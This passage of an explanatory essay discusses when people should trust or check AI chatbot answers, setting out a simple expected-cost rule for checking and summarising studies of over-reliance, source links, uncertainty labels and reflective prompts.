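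Designers can partly escape the circle by testing the system on claims that experts have settled. But according to the paper, experts tend to settle the easier questions first, so success on those is weak evidence of how the system will do on questions still in dispute. Human fact-checkers face the circle too, but they can challenge each other. Designers can test only a small sample of an AI system's decisions, according to the paper, and need public debate to find the other mistakes. If the system hides posts by the people who would have objected, it removes one way of correcting its mistakes.

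The paper presents this as a risk but does not measure it. AI might also harm human intermediaries financially. Few people in the Pew Research Center's study clicked the links in Google's AI summaries, and a newspaper that loses readers has less money for reporting. In the Birmingham case, The Sunday Times showed the police's claims to Dutch police and published their denials. An AI system that ranked official statements above press reports could have made that article harder to find, although one that checked a fixture list could have caught the error about the West Ham match. The paper allows for such checks because it accepts AI as one of many intermediaries that can challenge each other.

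## When to accept an answer without checking

Checking everything a chatbot says would leave little time saved by using it, but a user who never checked would sooner or later act on an invented answer. Philosophers have proposed epistemic vigilance and healthy distrust as attitudes that avoid both extremes. Neither is a way to determine how much checking a particular answer needs, but it can help to compare the effort a check would take with the consequences of an error.

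### Vigilance and healthy distrust

Epistemic vigilance means watching for signs that a source is mistaken or dishonest while still learning from it, so it is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) compares it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also keep track of where other people are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody looks aggressive or absent-minded.

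*Caveat Usor*, a paper whose title means "let the user beware", applies the idea to AI. It adopts Nguyen's account, on which a person trusts a system if she doesn't question its answers. Vigilance is then a disposition to start questioning the system when signs of malfunction appear. It doesn't include actively searching for such signs, which the paper considers incompatible with trust. A vigilant user would therefore accept a chatbot's answers without checking them until she noticed a sign of malfunction, such as the chatbot dating the *Mona Lisa* to 1815.

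This works only if errors leave signs that she can recognise. Sperber and colleagues raise a similar problem for the theory that people believe what they hear by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it. People could hardly recognise those circumstances unless they were already paying some attention. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had supported the theory with experiments on statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star". Participants who were distracted when they learned that a statement was false tended to remember it as true. But the participants had no stake in whether these statements were true. Uri Hasson and colleagues found no automatic acceptance when the falsehood of a statement mattered more, as with "Patrick is a good father".

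People may be more careful when more is at stake, but they also need some sign that an answer could be wrong. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger in human communication is deception, so people look for motives to lie. An AI system can invent a side effect of a medicine without any such motive.

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) defines healthy distrust as a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular way of using AI. Its example is a health insurer that uses AI to predict customers' illnesses and raises some premiums as a result. Even if independent agencies have certified the system, a customer may reasonably distrust it, because the insurer profits when the system overestimates her risk. She may also think that no machine should make such a decision.

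A vigilant user trusts the system until something seems wrong with its answers. Healthy distrust can begin before she sees any answers, and greater accuracy might not remove it, because it concerns who is using the system and for what purpose. If a chatbot recommends a hotel, a vigilant user might look up an address that seems odd, while a user with healthy distrust might ask whether the hotel paid for the recommendation.

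Paaßen and colleagues accept that people can distrust one thing only by trusting something else. A doctor who rejects an AI system's diagnosis, for example, is trusting her own experience. Many people have no such experience, and others must follow a system's decision even if they distrust it. Paaßen and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take by their own decisions, and dangers, which they face whatever they decide. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine takes a risk and can choose to check the answer. The insurer's customer faces a danger, and finding an error won't help her unless she can make the insurer correct it.

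### What a check is worth

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, and acting on a wrong answer would cost the user L. A check costs c in money or time and catches an error with probability d. Without the check, her expected loss is (1 − p) × L. With it, her expected loss is (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L + c, because she pays for the check and still suffers from any errors it misses. The check is worthwhile if

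(1 − p) × d × L > c

For example, let p be 0.95, d be 0.8 and c be £10. If an error would cost £500, the check saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = £20 on average, so she should do it. If an error would cost £100, the check saves only £4 on average and isn't worth £10. She would break even if an error cost £250.

Pritchard's advice to find independent support is in effect advice to choose a check with a high d. A second chatbot that shares many of the first one's errors might have a d of only 0.3, and asking it would save £7.50 on average even with £500 at stake. Such a small saving would be a reason to find a better check rather than to accept the answer.

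Checks can also make people reject right answers. If a check makes people reject 5 per cent of right answers, and each mistake costs £100, it adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 100 = £4.75 to the cost of checking. The check would still be worthwhile with £500 at stake, because it would save £20 and cost £14.75.

Long answers need more care than short ones. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the probability of at least one error is

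1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The answer therefore probably contains an error, although each claim is probably true. If each error would cost £100 separately, the user still has no reason to spend £10 checking each claim. But perhaps a client would reject the whole report over a single error, so that one or more errors would cost her £1,000 in total. Checking all 20 claims would then cost £200 and reduce the chance of a remaining error from 64 to 18 per cent, which would lower her expected loss by about £460. Errors often occur together, such as when several claims come from one bad source. With the same average accuracy, fewer answers would then contain errors, but those answers would tend to contain more of them.

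### When the user cannot estimate p

The rule's main weakness is that users seldom know p. Error rates vary too much between models and topics for an average to determine p for a particular answer, and a user who estimates p at 0.95 may only be judging how convincing the answer sounds.

She can sometimes decide without estimating p, by working out how sure she would need to be to skip the check. Under the rule, she can skip it if p is at least 1 − c/(d × L). With the same £10 check, that threshold is 87.5 per cent if an error would cost £100 and 97.5 per cent if it would cost £500. If an error would cost £100,000, she would need to be about 99.99 per cent sure, and she is unlikely to have evidence that good. If an error would cost less than £12.50, a £10 check isn't worthwhile even if the answer is certainly wrong.

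Suppose she knows only that p is between 0.8 and 0.99. She can then skip the check if an error would cost less than £62.50, and should do it if an error would cost more than £1,250. Her uncertainty about p matters only if the cost falls between those amounts. In that case, a cheaper check may help, such as asking the question again in a new conversation, even though it misses more errors.

The rule can also lead to bad decisions if users count only their own losses. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing may pay a fine, but the client could lose the lawsuit, so L should include the client's loss. The rule does not help with errors of omission, because the answer then contains no false claim to look up.

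Treating each answer separately also leaves out what the user learns from checking. If she looks up a few unimportant answers each week, she learns where the chatbot tends to go wrong, which improves her later estimates of p. She also practises the skills she needs to notice mistakes. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even if that one answer doesn't justify the effort.

Few people will do this arithmetic in the middle of a conversation, and someone who has stopped questioning the chatbot won't think to do it. Deciding in advance which kinds of answer to check is more practical. For example, a parent could decide to always look up medicine doses but accept spellings without checking.

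### From a menu to a marriage

A traveller who uses a chatbot to translate a menu can usually accept the result. If it is wrong, she may get a dish she didn't expect. If she has a severe nut allergy, the translation is just as likely to be right, but an error could kill her, so she should ask the waiter, and probably have him ask the kitchen.

A parent who asks a chatbot for a child's dose of a medicine should check the answer every time. Reading the leaflet in the box takes her a minute, and its figures don't come from the chatbot. She needs to check the strength of the product as well as the child's age or weight, because a correct dose of one syrup can be wrong for another. If she can't find the answer in the leaflet, she can call a pharmacist.

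Searching for a cited case in a legal database takes a few minutes and should expose an invented one, but someone has to read the ruling to find out whether a real case says what the chatbot claims. A lawyer who plans to cite the case in court should do both, while a tenant who is only curious about where a rule came from may not need to do either.

News summaries often contain errors, but a mistake usually does little harm because most readers don't act on what they read. A mistake matters more if the reader is about to pass the story on, sell shares or decide how to vote. She should then open a linked article, check whether it supports the summary and look at its date.

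The rule is of little use to someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. She can't look up the right answer, so d is close to zero, and there may be no single right answer. She may also be seeking thick trust, and want to talk to someone who cares what happens to her and would tell her if she was being unfair. A chatbot's sympathy is poor evidence that it would do either, and it has heard only her side.

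She can still use the AI for tasks that need only thin trust. It could explain how the law treats a shared mortgage, which she could confirm with a solicitor, or describe how the quarrel might look to her husband. She has better reason to ask a friend or counsellor for a judgement about the marriage itself. They may be wrong too, but a friend who knows the couple might notice what she has left out.

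### The cost of too little trust

Even if checks are often worthwhile, there may be good reasons not to be suspicious of everything. Levy, in *In trust we trust*, discusses two betrayals of trust among academics, one involving hoax articles and the other a false identity on social media. He argues that these cases don't show that people should be less trusting in such settings, because acquiring knowledge depends on trust. He also thinks people can't intentionally reduce their trust in those settings. His cases involve people, so chatbots may deserve more suspicion. But if Levy is right about what people can control, telling users to be more sceptical may achieve less than telling them to make specific checks, such as looking up doses.

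Suspicion also causes errors. Paaßen and colleagues cite research by Ruth Mayo, who says that a distrustful frame of mind makes people more sensitive to false information but also more likely to reject true information. She recommends pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate, although this helps only people who already know something about the subject.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured both kinds of mistake among doctors. Each doctor diagnosed 30 invented patients, choosing from four possible conditions. The doctor first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer and confidence, and could change her answer. After learning the correct diagnosis, she rated her trust in the system from 0 to 10.

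Doctors with low trust in the AI rejected its diagnosis 68 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, compared with 40 per cent for other doctors. Doctors with high trust accepted its diagnosis 26 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and was wrong, compared with 8 per cent for other doctors. Overall, the doctors rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. That was partly reasonable, since they were right in 74 per cent of cases on their own and the AI was right in only 71 per cent.

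*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested a stronger system, GPT-4, with fifty doctors working through difficult cases. Doctors who could use it scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports research that attributes the worse performance of people working with AI, compared with the AI alone, to over-reliance. Over-reliance can't be the whole explanation, because people who accepted every answer would score the same as the AI. Those who score lower must be rejecting some right answers or failing to get them from the AI. Either could have happened in Goh and colleagues' trial. The researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, and the doctors may have asked it less useful questions.

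In a later trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how to manage patients' care, which involves weighing options as well as making a diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, so doctors working with AI do not always do worse than the AI.

Too little trust seems to be less of a problem when people know little about the subject. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. They agreed with its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Unlike the doctors, most of these people had no considered opinion to defend. Advice to be more suspicious may therefore suit a casual user better than a specialist who already tends to overrule the system.

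### Pauses, sources and warnings

Designers can try to make people question wrong answers without also making them reject right ones. Srinivasan and Thomason found that making people wait 10 seconds reduced over-reliance when their trust was high, but a pause didn't help when trust was low. They also had the system explain reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced mistaken reliance and mistaken rejection by up to 38 per cent and improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent. But the system depended on users reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately predict very high or low trust from people's behaviour alone, so it would be hard to time these interventions in an ordinary chatbot.

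Sources can help too. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions after seeing an AI system's answer to each one. Half of the AI system's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
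|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

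Some explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. Vigilance depends on visible signs such as these contradictions, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers that came with them.

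Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. If opening a source caused the whole difference, it corrected only about a sixth of the errors. In the checking rule, d would then be about 0.17, far below 0.8, even though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant. The comparison is rough because people chose whether to open the links, but it suggests that a quick look at a source is much less useful than finding the passage that settles the question.

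Links can also do harm if people treat them as proof. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier findings that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim poorly. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) makes the same point about fabricated references.

Stated uncertainty has had mixed results. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with labels for confidence or sources. The labels slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Ordinary users usually don't learn this before they act, so even a small effect could matter. The study did not measure whether the labels helped people make better decisions.

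The eight users interviewed also disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the system had already checked, so she wouldn't need to.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found a similar danger in more detailed warnings. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marking uncertain relations between parts of an answer led people to open fewer links and search the web less. Users may take such markings as a sign that the answer has already been checked.

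Another approach is to ask users questions that make them think, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some were asked no questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often. The difference was significant when they were compared with people who considered changes, but not when they were compared with people who were asked no questions. A further analysis that accounted for differences between participants linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback.

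*Engaging with AI* (2025) had more encouraging results. Reflective questions made people more likely to follow the AI's correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones, although they still tended to follow the wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but people often found the most effective methods frustrating. *Who Does What?* (2026) adds that such methods may sometimes make automation bias worse and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. If a chatbot interrupted people with warnings when they asked about menus as well as medicine, they would probably learn to click past them.

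### The source the user would otherwise have

Sometimes a user has to decide whether to act on an answer she can't check, or can't check in time. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, G what she would gain by acting on a right answer, and L what she would lose by acting on a wrong one. She should act if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Suppose p is 0.95 and G is £100. If L is £500, her expected gain is £95 and her expected loss is £25, so she should act. If L is £5,000, her expected loss rises to £250, and she would do better to wait.

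The user should also compare the chatbot with whatever she would use instead. A neighbour who is right 80 per cent of the time is a worse source than a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time, however much the neighbour cares about her. If acting on a right answer gains the user £100 and acting on a wrong one loses her £500, she would lose £20 on average by following the neighbour's advice and gain £70 by following the chatbot's. But the neighbour may answer only when she thinks she knows. If she is right 98 per cent of the time when she does answer, following her advice would gain the user £88 on average. The user should then ask the neighbour first and use the chatbot for the questions the neighbour can't answer.

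An expert will often be a better source than either, but experts can make mistakes with AI too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public who judged tutoring decisions with an AI system's help. When the system's label was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the public. Someone who asks an expert to check an AI's answer should therefore ask for her opinion before showing her the answer.

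A chatbot's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to whether it will help people. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the people without them.

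The difficulty arose partly because users left out important details and did not always take up the models' correct suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from users. But a patient deciding between a chatbot and a pharmacist should consider how well each would do with the information she is likely to give. The pharmacist may see that she looks ill, or ask about a medicine she hadn't thought to mention.
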